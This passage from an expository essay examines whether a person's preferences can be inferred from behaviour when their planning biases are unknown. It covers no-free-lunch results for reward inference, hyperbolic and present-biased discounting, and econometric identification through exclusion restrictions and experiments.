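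- The *indifferent planner* always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. On this account the person does everything for its own sake and never errs.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the greedy one. On this account the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

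Any explanation that fits the behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour. If the person plans well, the negated pair describes someone who skilfully brings about whatever they least want. A machine that accepted this description and tried to help would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

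The possible loss is large. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a machine whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They proved that if the machine cannot rule out any reward function or any form of corruption, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret.

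The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R. Suppose under R the available policies earn between −10 and 10, and the machine's policy earns 4, so its regret is 6. Under −R the same policy earns −4 while the best earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for every policy, so the larger is always at least 10. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to a machine that sees a person's behaviour and knows nothing about the planner. A referee of their paper objected that this added little to the earlier theorem, and saw the argument about simplicity as the real contribution. The bound also concerns only the worst case, so we can't infer from it how likely a machine is to make such an error.

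### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help infer a reward when the bias is unknown. They measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, a short program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. Other short programs turn the policy into each of the three degenerate pairs, so their complexity is also close to the minimum. The negated pair differs from the original by only two minus signs, so it is about as complex as the original.

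The length of these programs depends on the computer language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions never add more than c to the complexity of a pair. They prove that, in such a language, the complexity of each degenerate pair is within c of the simplest pair's, and the complexity of the negated pair is within c of the original's. The proof follows largely from the definition, and how small c must be is a matter of judgement. They acknowledge that the result is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the correct pair as the single symbol 0.

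The size of c matters because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the prior would favour the original pair over its negation by about 1,000 to 1. But another language could favour the negation. For example, an economist might describe a driver as maximising a reward, and an engineer might describe the same driver as minimising a cost. Each description is shorter in a language built for it, and the engineer's becomes the negated pair if we read the cost as what the driver wants. A referee raised a related problem with an earlier version of the proof. If the constant is large, an enormous number of pairs count as nearly simplest.

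The last step of the argument is only a conjecture. It holds that any pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons:

- A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
- People disagree about what counts as a bias, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.
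- Nobody has found a simple rule for deriving preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

The first reason is weak, because human behaviour is complex, and a complex pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. The disagreement is better evidence, since it suggests that choosing a pair adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. If the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior might favour the right pair, but only by the margin c, which depends on the language.

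Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures. Penalising slow programs doesn't count against the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the penalties that machine-learning researchers use to keep models simple, though he thinks those would probably fail too.

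### Testing the explanations by experiment

Armstrong and Mindermann claim in their abstract that observing the agent in more environments cannot remove this ambiguity, but in the body of the paper they claim only that it cannot *necessarily* do so. Their theorems do not settle which claim is right, because they cover only planners defined for one fixed environment. Shah and colleagues use a planner that takes both an environment and a reward as inputs, so we can work out what each explanation predicts when the environment changes.

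In an invented example, a person is either fit or unfit. Exercising gives them a reward of −1, a day of being fit is worth 3, they discount exponentially with γ = 0.9, and they always choose the better action. Exercise is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so they exercise every day. An injury then keeps them unfit whatever they do, so exercise is worth −1 and they rest. While they are still injured, an experimenter pays them 2 for each session, which makes exercise worth −1 + 2 = 1, and they start again.

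| Explanation of the daily exercise | Prediction after the injury | Prediction when injured and paid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct planner and reward | Rests | Exercises |
| Greedy, rewarded for exercising | Exercises | Exercises |
| Anti-greedy, punished for exercising | Exercises | Rests |
| Indifferent, one stored policy | Exercises | Exercises |
| Indifferent, a stored policy for each environment | Rests | Rests |
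| Negated pair | Rests | Rests |

Neither the greedy planner nor the anti-greedy planner can explain the person's behaviour after the injury. Both choose actions using only the immediate reward, so with a fixed reward their choices cannot depend on where the actions lead. More generally, neither explanation can be right if an agent's behaviour changes when only the dynamics change. This argument requires the observer to decide in advance which features of the situation the reward may depend on. Otherwise, being injured could count as a new state in which the person is rewarded for resting, and the greedy planner could still explain the behaviour.

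The indifferent planner can fit the change by storing a policy for every environment. In a maze of 100 squares with five actions, a policy can take up to 232 bits to write down, so policies for 20 mazes could take more than 4,600. A real planner with a fixed reward doesn't grow as mazes are added, so simplicity now counts against the stored list. But the indifferent planner could instead contain a copy of the correct planner and reward, use them to compute the right policy in each environment, and ignore whatever reward it receives as input. It would then be only slightly longer than the correct pair, and no change in the dynamics could refute it.

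No change in the dynamics rules out the negated pair either, because −p(−R) = p(R) holds in each environment separately. Shah and colleagues make the same point about an optimal demonstrator. Even if the observer assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in every environment, the negated reward still predicts everything the demonstrator does.

An experimenter can distinguish the correct pair from the negated pair by paying the person. If the payment adds a known payoff E, the correct pair predicts p(R + E). The negated pair starts from −R, so with the payment its reward is −R + E, and it predicts −p(−R + E) = p(R − E), as if the payment were a fine. In the example, the negated pair predicts that the injured person, when paid, will act as if exercise were worth −3 and keep resting. If they exercise instead, that refutes the negated pair and both kinds of indifferent planner, which ignore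 rewards and so predict that payment makes no difference. The payment has to be large enough to change what the person does. At 0.5 a session, both pairs predict rest.

This inference assumes that the person values the payment. If they instead dislike money as much as we suppose they like it, the added payoff is −E, and the negated pair predicts −p(−R − E) = p(R + E), which matches the observed behavior. The experiment therefore establishes the direction of the person's preferences only given an assumption about whether they like money. In repeated IRL, a known task reward provides a unit for measuring an optimal agent's preferences. When the planner is unknown, the observer also needs a known reward to tell what the agent wants from what it doesn't want.

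### What restores identification

An explanation can pass both tests and still be wrong, as the following addition to the published arguments shows. Take any wrong reward R′, and define a planner that adds R − R′ to whatever reward it receives and then plans as p does. Given R′, it returns p(R), which is the observed policy. Given R′ + E, it returns p(R + E), which is the observed response to payment. This holds in every environment with the same states and actions.

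In the example, suppose the person is a compulsive exerciser. A session really costs them 5, but they act as if it had an extra benefit of 4. They exercise when healthy, rest when injured and start again when paid 2, as does the person for whom a session costs 1. Further changes to the dynamics or the payments will not distinguish the two. So for any reward, some planner would produce the results of all these experiments, just as some planner would produce a single policy.

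To exclude such planners, the observer has to restrict the family of planners they consider. A family defined by present bias, for instance, applies a single number β to all delayed rewards, so it excludes planners that add a special bonus for exercise. An experiment can then recover both the bias and the preference. In the earlier example, the person with present bias values a day of fitness at 10, and their log-odds of exercising are 5.4 higher when they are healthy than when they are injured. If the experimenter now gives them something worth exactly 1 on each day that they are fit, the log-odds rise by 0.54, whereas an unbiased person's would rise by 0.9. The ratio of these two increases gives β = 0.6, and dividing 5.4 by 0.54 gives the correct value of 10.

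This calculation also assumes that the planner stays the same across circumstances. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they look for a simple planner that fits them all. They call this assumption strong. It is reasonable for variations on a single task, but people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use task-specific rules of thumb, so a value of β estimated from a person's decisions about the gym may be wrong for their decisions about a pension.

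Armstrong gives an example of an intervention that may change the agent itself. A simple machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. Flipping the switch again sends it back to the first. The machine may want to press the first button and be coerced by the switch, it may want to press the second and be freed by the switch, or the switch may change what it wants. We know the machine's entire program, and the program fits all three explanations. For a person, the switch might be a drug or a manipulative advertisement. Before using the agent's later behaviour as evidence, an observer must decide whether the intervention changed its preferences.

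When no payoff is known, an observer can instead assume that the agent is close to optimal, an alternative that Shah and colleagues present. This assumption rules out the negated reward when the agent plans well and the stakes are high, but the observer can still infer small preferences backwards. Suppose someone exercises every day, their reward depends only on whether they are fit or unfit, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If they are exactly optimal, they like being fit at least as much as being unfit. If they may be giving up as much as 1 in total discounted reward, they could prefer being unfit by up to 0.1 a day. With both rewards between −1 and 1, the share of possible reward pairs consistent with the behaviour rises from 50% to about 55%.

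### How much this matters in practice

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious constraints would remove most of the danger. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, when it could just as easily have caused a serious injury. Anyone could see which of these outcomes the commenter wanted, the commenter argued, and a modest collection of such cases would exclude vast numbers of dangerous rewards. Armstrong replied that particular rewards are easy to exclude, but that a great many wrong ones would remain, and that excluding enough of them would amount to specifying the right reward by hand.

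Both are partly right. The sandwich is evidence against the negated reward, but only because we already know that people do not want to be stabbed, which is the kind of normative assumption that the theorem shows is needed. Such cases establish the direction of strong preferences but reveal little about how much of a person's exercise comes from compulsion, which is not obvious to anyone. How much an error matters depends on what a machine does with the answer. An error that is tolerable in a machine that reminds people to go to the gym would be serious in one that decides how they spend their lives.

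People often agree when they infer each other's preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to them too. If they succeed, they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A machine might be able to use the same assumptions, but people often apply them without being able to state them.

Another approach would be to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is rational under both. If we could read her decision procedure, we might see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. We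 would still need to work out what the parts of the procedure represent, since they are not labeled in the brain. Telling Alice what Bob holds would also separate the two accounts, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, but we would again have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants.

The ambiguity is harmless if a machine only has to imitate an expert, because every pair that fits the expert's behaviour predicts the same behaviour. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose argument Shah and colleagues date to 2015, points out that a machine meant to do better than the expert has to separate the expert's mistakes from the behaviour it should keep. This requires a model of human error, which he calls "the main affair" in goal inference. Such a model is difficult to learn from data because models are usually judged by how accurately they predict, and accurate prediction leads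 only to imitation.

Christiano isolates this difficulty with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this version wide open, and thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question is ill-defined. His argument is informal, but it implies a limit on what experiments can do. The table already contains the person's response to every change in dynamics, payments or information that they could observe. An experiment can fill in entries that passive data would leave blank, but the observer still needs an assumption, such as that the person values the payment, to infer preferences from the completed table.

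Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and he doubts the same methods would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later is also a narrow domain, and economists have a specific model of the errors people make in it.

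## What does passive data show about an agent that discounts hyperbolically?

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, exercise has an immediate utility of −16 and a later utility of 30. An observer would see the naive hyperbolic agent buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising. The agent does this because its preference reverses at the gym door.

An agent with no bias could do the same. We can extend the published example with an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, gets a reward of 1 from owning the membership card and gets a benefit of only 10 from exercise. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 10 = −7 to this agent, so it goes home, as it had planned from the start.

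The first agent might welcome a friend who makes it go in, but the second would be annoyed. Watching them for longer would not help us tell them apart, because each would repeat the same two actions. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more. If it discounts exponentially, its choices determine its reward function up to potential shaping. Skalse and Abate work out what the choices determine when the discounting is not exponential.

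### What noisy choices reveal

The naive and the sophisticated agent both have Boltzmann versions, which differ in how they value an action. The naive agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted reward of the best plan from the next state, judged by today's discount weights. The sophisticated agent instead adds the discounted reward of the actions it will actually prefer later. Neither agent accounts for the random errors it will make in its later choices.

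With λ = 1, the naive agent values buying at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys about 73% of the time. At the gym door it values exercising at −1, so it exercises after about 27% of its purchases. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will go home, so it values buying at −1 and buys only 27% of the time.

These frequencies rule out the exponential agent with a benefit of 10, which would exercise on fewer than one visit in a thousand, but not exponential discounting in general. If the benefit is 16.7, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 16.7 ≈ −1, and an exponential agent that enjoys owning the card buys and exercises exactly as often as the naive hyperbolic one.

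Even an observer who knows that the agent is naive, and knows its discount function and λ, cannot recover its reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour determines the reward only up to what they call naive potential shaping. Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state s, switching from one to the other lowers the naive value of every action by the same amount Φ(s), so the agent's choices stay the same, as with ordinary shaping. An analogous theorem holds for sophisticated agents, with sophisticated potential shaping in place of naive.

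Under exponential discounting, a simple formula gives the shaped reward for any Φ. No such formula exists under hyperbolic discounting, because the agent will apply different relative weights to the same rewards tomorrow, so its value today is not its immediate reward plus a fixed fraction of its value tomorrow. Skalse and Abate instead construct the shaped reward backwards from the end of the episode, choosing each state's rewards after those of the states that follow it.

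If the benefit of exercise in the gym example is 2 instead of 30 and the effort is worth −2, the value of exercising stays at −1, since −2 + 2/2 = −1. When the agent decides whether to buy, exercising and enjoying the benefit is worth −2/2 + 2/3. This is negative, so the naive agent no longer plans to exercise. For it to keep buying 73% of the time, buying must itself be worth 1. The sophisticated agent never expected to exercise, so its cost of buying stays at 1.

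| Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Later benefit | Naive agent buys | Sophisticated agent buys | Either exercises after buying | Best plan with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 73% | 27% | 27% | Buy and exercise |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 73% | 73% | 27% | Buy, then go home |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 27% | 27% | 27% | Go home at once |

An observer who knows that the agent is naive cannot distinguish the top row's reward from the middle row's, and one who knows that it is sophisticated cannot distinguish the top row's from the bottom row's. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is also cannot tell a naive agent with the top row's reward from a sophisticated agent with the middle row's, because they behave the same way.

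### Predicting what a patient agent would do

Someone who wants to help a hyperbolic agent may want to know what it would do if it discounted exponentially. The last column of the table shows this for γ = 0.9. With the top row's reward, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 at the gym door, so the agent would exercise. With the middle row's reward, it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, so the agent would go home. Even with the right model of the agent and unlimited data, the observer can't tell whether it would exercise if it discounted exponentially.

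Skalse and Abate prove in two theorems that this problem is general. Both theorems concern an observer who sees an agent with one discount function and wants to predict how an agent with the same reward but a different discount function would behave.

The first theorem, Theorem 8, applies whenever the two discount functions differ at some delay t that can occur in a state space of the given size. In that case, there is an environment where every reward function has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but a different prediction. The proof uses a fork where the agent can either end the episode at once or set off along a path. It adds x to the reward for ending, and adds x divided by the observed agent's weight at delay t to the reward t steps along the path. Both options then change by x for the observed agent, so its choices stay the same, but they change by different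 amounts for the other agent. For example, if the observed agent's weights are 1/(1+t), the delay is 10 and x is 1, the proof adds 1 to the immediate reward and 11 to the later one. The hyperbolic agent values each addition at 1, while an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the later one at 3.8. A large enough positive or negative x reverses the exponential agent's choice.

Theorem 9 extends the result beyond that environment to nearly all episodic ones. It requires only that the agent's actions affect the probability of reaching some state, and that the two discount functions give different weights to the next step. The proof adds x to the reward for entering such a state and subtracts x/w from the reward for leaving it, where w is the weight the observed agent gives the next step. In the gym example, the hyperbolic agent's w is one half, so the proof adds x to the reward for buying and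 subtracts 2x from the reward for both actions at the gym door. These changes cancel for the hyperbolic agent, but they lower the value of buying by 0.8x for an agent with γ = 0.9. Buying was worth 8.9 to that agent, so it stays away if x exceeds about 11.1.

With x that large, going home after buying would leave the agent worse off by more than 22, which is implausible for a real gym-goer. An observer with sensible limits on the size of rewards could exclude this rival, but not the middle row of the table, whose numbers are small and fit an ordinary person.

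The theorems apply equally to two exponential discounters with different values of γ. With an exponential agent, though, the observer typically wants the best policy at the agent's own discount rate, which potential shaping doesn't affect. When the agent discounts hyperbolically, an observer who regards the reversals as mistakes wants the best policy under a discount function that the agent doesn't have.

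### Where the theorems apply

Both theorems cover only episodic environments, in which every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. The restriction is there because the sum of the hyperbolic weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, grows without limit, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value. The restriction also means that the agent never returns to a state it has left, so a person who decides every morning whether to go to the gym fits this framework only if each day counts as a new state.

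In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, which has no fixed limit, an agent can either take a reward of 1 and almost certainly face the same choice again two steps later, or set off towards a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps. If the agent expects to take the small reward every time, doing so is worth about 3.0, and setting off now is better, at 3.3. But if it expects to set off next time, taking one more small reward first is better still, at about 4.1. Neither fixed choice is consistent with the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, so a sophisticated agent has to randomise. An observer who attributed all randomness to mistakes would misread this agent.

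Sophistication can also leave behaviour undetermined in episodic environments. Suppose the agent will later be indifferent between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 one step later. One step before that choice, its earlier self prefers the larger reward, because the two are then worth 1/2 and 2/3. Whether the earlier self should head towards the choice depends on how the later self breaks the tie. Skalse and Abate assume that the later self picks each option with equal probability, though humans may well break ties less evenly.

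They do not extend their exact characterisation to resolute agents, which keep to their initial ranking. A resolute agent may act differently in the same state at different times, but the reward in their framework cannot depend on time, so the backward construction fails. They also leave open which of their models fits people best. All their results describe the ambiguity that remains for an observer who knows the discount function, but in most applications the observer has to infer that too.

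### When the discounting is unknown

Economists have studied this harder case with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where the unknowns are β and δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume a sophisticated agent that chooses an action in each of a fixed number of periods. Its payoff from an action is the action's utility (the economists' term for reward) plus a random shock that only the agent sees. The observer knows the transition probabilities and how often the agent chooses each action in every state and period. One reference action has a utility of 0.

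Their first theorem is that these data contain no information about β and δ. For any values of the two parameters, exactly one utility function produces the observed choices. The proof works backwards from the last period, where there is no future to consider, so the log-odds of each action equal its utility. The observer can use these utilities to calculate the value of arriving in each state in the last period. In the period before, the log-odds equal the utility plus βδ times the action's effect on that future value. The observer has assumed β and δ and already knows the future value, so subtracting the second term gives the utility. The observer repeats this step for each earlier period.

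In an invented two-day example, a fit person exercises 80% of the time on the second and last day, and an unfit person 50%. Exercising that day is therefore worth log 4, or 1.39, to the fit person and 0 to the unfit one. In this model, the value of reaching a state is minus the logarithm of the probability of the reference action, here resting. Being fit is therefore worth −log 0.2 = 1.61 and being unfit −log 0.5 = 0.69, a difference of 0.92. On the first day, exercising makes the person fit and resting makes them unfit. They exercise 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41, so the utility of exercising on the first day is 0.41 − 0.92βδ.

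An observer who assumes that the person ignores the future (βδ = 0) concludes that they enjoy exercise, with a utility of 0.41, while one who assumes that βδ = 0.9 concludes that they dislike it, with a utility of −0.42. Both assumptions fit the record perfectly, as does any value of βδ in between.

An unfit person's last day is worth 0.69 entirely because of the shocks. Both actions have a utility of 0, but the person can take whichever happens to suit them better that day. Agents in economists' models foresee this advantage, while Skalse and Abate's agents ignore it, so the two approaches can lead to slightly different inferred rewards from the same frequencies.

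### Exclusion restrictions

To learn about discounting from passive data, the observer has to assume something about utility. The usual assumption is an exclusion restriction, which here means that an action has the same utility in two states but different future consequences.

Suppose that in the two-day example a virus sometimes goes round, and a session on a virus day makes the person fit only half the time. If sessions are just as pleasant on virus days as on ordinary days, their utility is the same on both. The person exercises on 60% of ordinary days and 55% of virus days, so the log-odds differ by 0.205. The effect of a session on future value is 0.92 on ordinary days and half that on virus days, a difference of 0.46. Dividing 0.205 by 0.46 gives βδ ≈ 0.45, and the utility of a session is then almost exactly 0.

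This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If the virus also makes a session less pleasant by 0.1, only half of the change in behaviour reflects concern for the future, and βδ is about 0.23.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) examines the method for ordinary exponential agents with an infinite horizon. It proves that one exclusion restriction leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, provided that we exclude values very close to 1, but can leave more than one. Applied researchers had commonly assumed that one restriction was enough to determine the discount factor. In the paper's example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. This can happen because the agent's response to a change in the future equals the discount factor multiplied by how much the change matters,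 which also depends on the discount factor. A low discount factor applied to a large difference can therefore produce the same response as a high one applied to a small difference.

A second exclusion restriction can help, because the true discount factor must satisfy both equations, while a false one may satisfy only one. A single restriction is enough if taking the reference action in the next period would erase all effects of today's choice, because the equation is then linear in the discount factor and has at most one solution. Problems in which an action resets the situation, such as replacing a worn engine, have this property.

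The restrictions can also show that the model is wrong. The model fits any pattern of choices without them, but once they are added, the equations sometimes have no solution. In that case, no discount factor is consistent with both the data and the assumption about utility.

Present bias adds a second unknown, so the observer needs more than two periods. In the two-day example, β and δ appear only as a product, so no number of exclusion restrictions could separate them. Abbring and colleagues show that in a three-period problem, second-period choices reveal βδ as before. First-period choices add information because the agent then weighs the third period by βδ². The agent would also like its second-period self to weigh the third period against the second by δ, but knows that this self will use βδ. Once the observer knows βδ, the first-period equation is linear in δ, so it has one solution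 as long as first-period choices affect the value of the third period.

With longer horizons, each exclusion restriction gives a polynomial equation in βδ and δ whose degree is the number of periods left. By Bézout's theorem, two such equations have at most as many solutions as the product of their degrees, unless the polynomials share a factor. For example, two restrictions on first-period utility in a ten-period problem leave at most 81 pairs of β and δ. With an infinite horizon, the maximum is the square of the number of states. Many of these solutions may be complex or lie outside the permitted range, so the number of candidates is often much smaller. Each remaining pair has its own utility function and fits the data equally well.

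### Why the product is easier to estimate than its parts

Even when choice data determine β and δ uniquely in theory, the two can be very hard to estimate separately in practice. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million agents with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, who made choices in three periods and moved between six states. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both parameters. They then generated 100 datasets with ordinary sampling error. The estimates of βδ stayed fairly close to the true value of 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4.

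This happens because β and δ are interchangeable everywhere in the equations except in one term, which involves βδ². Compare the simulated agent with an unbiased one whose discount factor is 0.4. Both give the next period a weight of 0.40, but the simulated agent gives the period after that a weight of 0.20, and the unbiased agent gives it 0.16. All the evidence of present bias has to come from this difference of 0.04 and from how the agent expects its later self to act.

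An observer who never considers present bias would notice nothing unusual in the data. When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to data from their biased agents, they obtained a discount factor of 0.40, so the agents looked impatient but time-consistent.

The same confusion may affect estimates from real data. Daljord and two other colleagues had earlier used an exponential model to study American households' purchases of margarine. Rivals' prices should not affect how much a shopper enjoys a brand, but they help predict future prices and so affect whether it is wise to become attached to the brand. This gives an exclusion restriction for every pair of situations that differ only in rivals' prices. The estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means shoppers give next month less than 3% of the weight they give today. Present bias could explain the estimate,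 since a β near 0.41 and a δ near 1 give the same product, but it is also possible that shoppers don't plan their margarine purchases.

Abbring and colleagues reanalysed these purchases with both parameters, using 3,400 pairs of situations. They state that β and δ were again difficult to separate, but their paper omits the empirical results. The text dates from May 2020, shortly before Daljord died. When his co-authors posted it in 2025, they left the results out because they did not have clearance to publish them and could no longer access the data. The simulation is the only evidence readers can examine for the claim that β and δ are difficult to separate. It uses a single set of parameters and only three periods, so longer records might separate them better.

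### Agents who misjudge their own bias

The method of Abbring and colleagues assumes that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it correctly predicts its own later behaviour. To calculate what the future is worth to the agent, the observer needs to know what the agent expects to do. The observer can infer a sophisticated agent's expectations from its later behaviour, but a naive agent's later choices don't show what it expected.

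In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang proposed a more ambitious model, which they used to study whether present bias affects women's decisions to have a mammogram. It allows for partial naivety, so the observer must also infer how far people underestimate their own bias. Fang and Wang offered a proof that exclusion restrictions identify such a model. Abbring and Daljord argue in a published comment that the main theorem has no implications for identification, and that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues add that Fang and Wang cited a result that doesn't cover their model to show that the agent's problem has a solution.

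Despite these objections to the proof, Abbring and colleagues think that Fang and Wang's model may well be identified. They are more confident about a related model that Marc Chan used to study welfare claimants, and say that the faulty proof does not invalidate his results.

Insecticide-treated bednets cost money now and protect against malaria later. Abbring and colleagues report that Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi proved in 2019 that a three-period model of demand for these nets has a single solution, even when people are partially naive, meaning that they partly misjudge their own bias. The proof requires a particular set of exclusion restrictions. Abbring and colleagues allow more general restrictions and longer horizons, but they have to assume that people are fully sophisticated and accept that several solutions may remain.

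### What the timing of a task reveals

Present bias is difficult to detect from when people complete a task, even though delay is the behaviour most people associate with it. An invented example shows why. Each person has three days to file a form. The effort required varies from day to day, and people learn how much filing would take each day only that morning. The observer sees when people file but not how much effort it takes them.

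Suppose first that the cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the person is sophisticated with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. On the last day they must file whatever the cost, which is 0.5 on average. On the second day they file if the cost is below 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so 30% of those who have not yet filed do so. On the first day the expected cost of waiting is 0.395, so they file if the cost is below 0.6 × 0.395 = 0.237, and about 24% file.

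Now suppose the person has no bias, and the cost is 0 on 24% of days, 0.7 on 6% and 1 on 70%. On the second day, waiting has an expected cost of 0.74, so the person files if the cost is 0 or 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. On the first day, waiting has an expected cost of 0.56, so they file only if the cost is 0, which happens 24% of the time.

The two explanations predict the same number of forms on every day. Unbiased people also wait for a convenient day and run out of days, so a rush before the deadline is not in itself evidence of procrastination. An observer who assumed that costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 could infer β = 0.6 from the second day alone, but that inference would depend entirely on the assumption about costs.

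### When natural variation can replace an experiment

The change that an exclusion restriction requires sometimes occurs without an experimenter. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. In the drug plans they describe, patients paid 25% of their prescription costs when their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who thinks only of the present would cut back after reaching $2,510, while one who thinks ahead would start earlier.

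Suppose a patient expects to pass the $2,510 limit before the end of the year and is deciding whether to buy an extra $100 of medicine now. It costs the patient $25 today, but it also brings the limit closer, so the patient will pay full price for another $100 of later purchases, an additional $75. The more heavily the patient weighs that later $75, the more expensive the extra medicine seems, so purchases under such a price schedule can reveal that weight.

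| Patient | Limit one month away | Limit six months away |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $25 | $25 |
| Exponential, 0.594 per month | $70 | $28 |
| Present-biased, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per month | $70 | $67 |
| Fully patient | $100 | $100 |

A month before the limit, the exponential and present-biased patients are indistinguishable because βδ is 0.594 for both. Six months before it, the costs they perceive differ by almost $40. Variation at widely different delays can therefore separate β from δ much better than the three-period simulation did, if patients look six months ahead.

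Comparing people at different distances from the limit is as good as an experiment only if they are otherwise alike. Patients who have spent $2,400 by June are probably sicker than those who have spent $1,000, and may need their medicine more. Their purchases would reflect their health as well as their patience. Loyalty schemes raise the same difficulty. Abbring and Daljord cite a study in which drivers bought petrol more often as they accumulated points towards a reward. This pattern could reveal how drivers discount the reward, but those with many points are also those who drive a lot. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving points to drivers at random. With passive data, the observer has to compare the same driver at different times or model the differences between drivers.

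Natural variation also fails if people don't notice it. A patient who has never heard of the $2,510 limit will behave exactly like a myopic one. Assuming rational expectations rules out such patients. An experimenter could instead tell them about the limit or ask what they expect to pay.

External changes come closest to meeting these conditions, such as a new price schedule that applies to everyone from a known date. They affect people regardless of their health or habits, and people usually notice them. Even so, Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions capture present bias only indirectly. They recommend basing methods on preference reversals and the demand for commitment, which are much easier to produce in an experiment than to find in a record of ordinary behaviour.

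## Which experiments separate impatience from preference?

Someone who takes a small reward now instead of a larger one later may be impatient, or may not value the larger reward much more than the smaller one. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing how soon the rewards arrive without changing the rewards.

### Moving the rewards

In Amin and Singh's maze, the agent gives up square x for square y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. To extend their example, suppose every other square is worth nothing and the agent is exactly indifferent at those distances. If it discounts exponentially with discount factor γ, γ⁴R(y) = γ¹¹R(x), so R(y)/R(x) = γ⁷. Square y is then worth 21% as much as x if γ = 0.8, and 48% as much if γ = 0.9. Amin and Singh can infer y's relative value from the distances because they assume the experimenter already knows γ.

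An experimenter who doesn't know γ can find it by offering the agent a choice between y for certain and a gamble that gives x with probability p and otherwise nothing, with all the outcomes the same number of steps away. The delay then affects both options equally, so the agent is indifferent when p = R(y)/R(x). If this happens at p = 0.48, the agent's indifference in the maze, where x is 7 steps farther away than y, implies that γ⁷ = 0.48 and γ is about 0.9. This method requires the agent to value a gamble at its expected reward, as Amin and Singh's own gambles do. More mazes of the same kind would not help, because only the gap of 7 steps matters to the agent, and it will also be indifferent when the squares are 1 and 8 steps away, or 9 and 16.

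For a hyperbolic agent, distances alone can be enough. Suppose each square pays once, on arrival, and the agent is indifferent when y is 1 step away and x is 3, and again when they are 4 and 9 steps away. Then

R(y)/R(x) = (1 + k)/(1 + 3k) = (1 + 4k)/(1 + 9k).

The solution is k = 1, which makes y worth half as much as x. k = 0 also solves the equation, but the agent would then value the two squares equally, and a single choice between them at the same distance would rule that out. The gap at which the agent switches has grown from 2 steps to 5, which cannot happen under exponential discounting.

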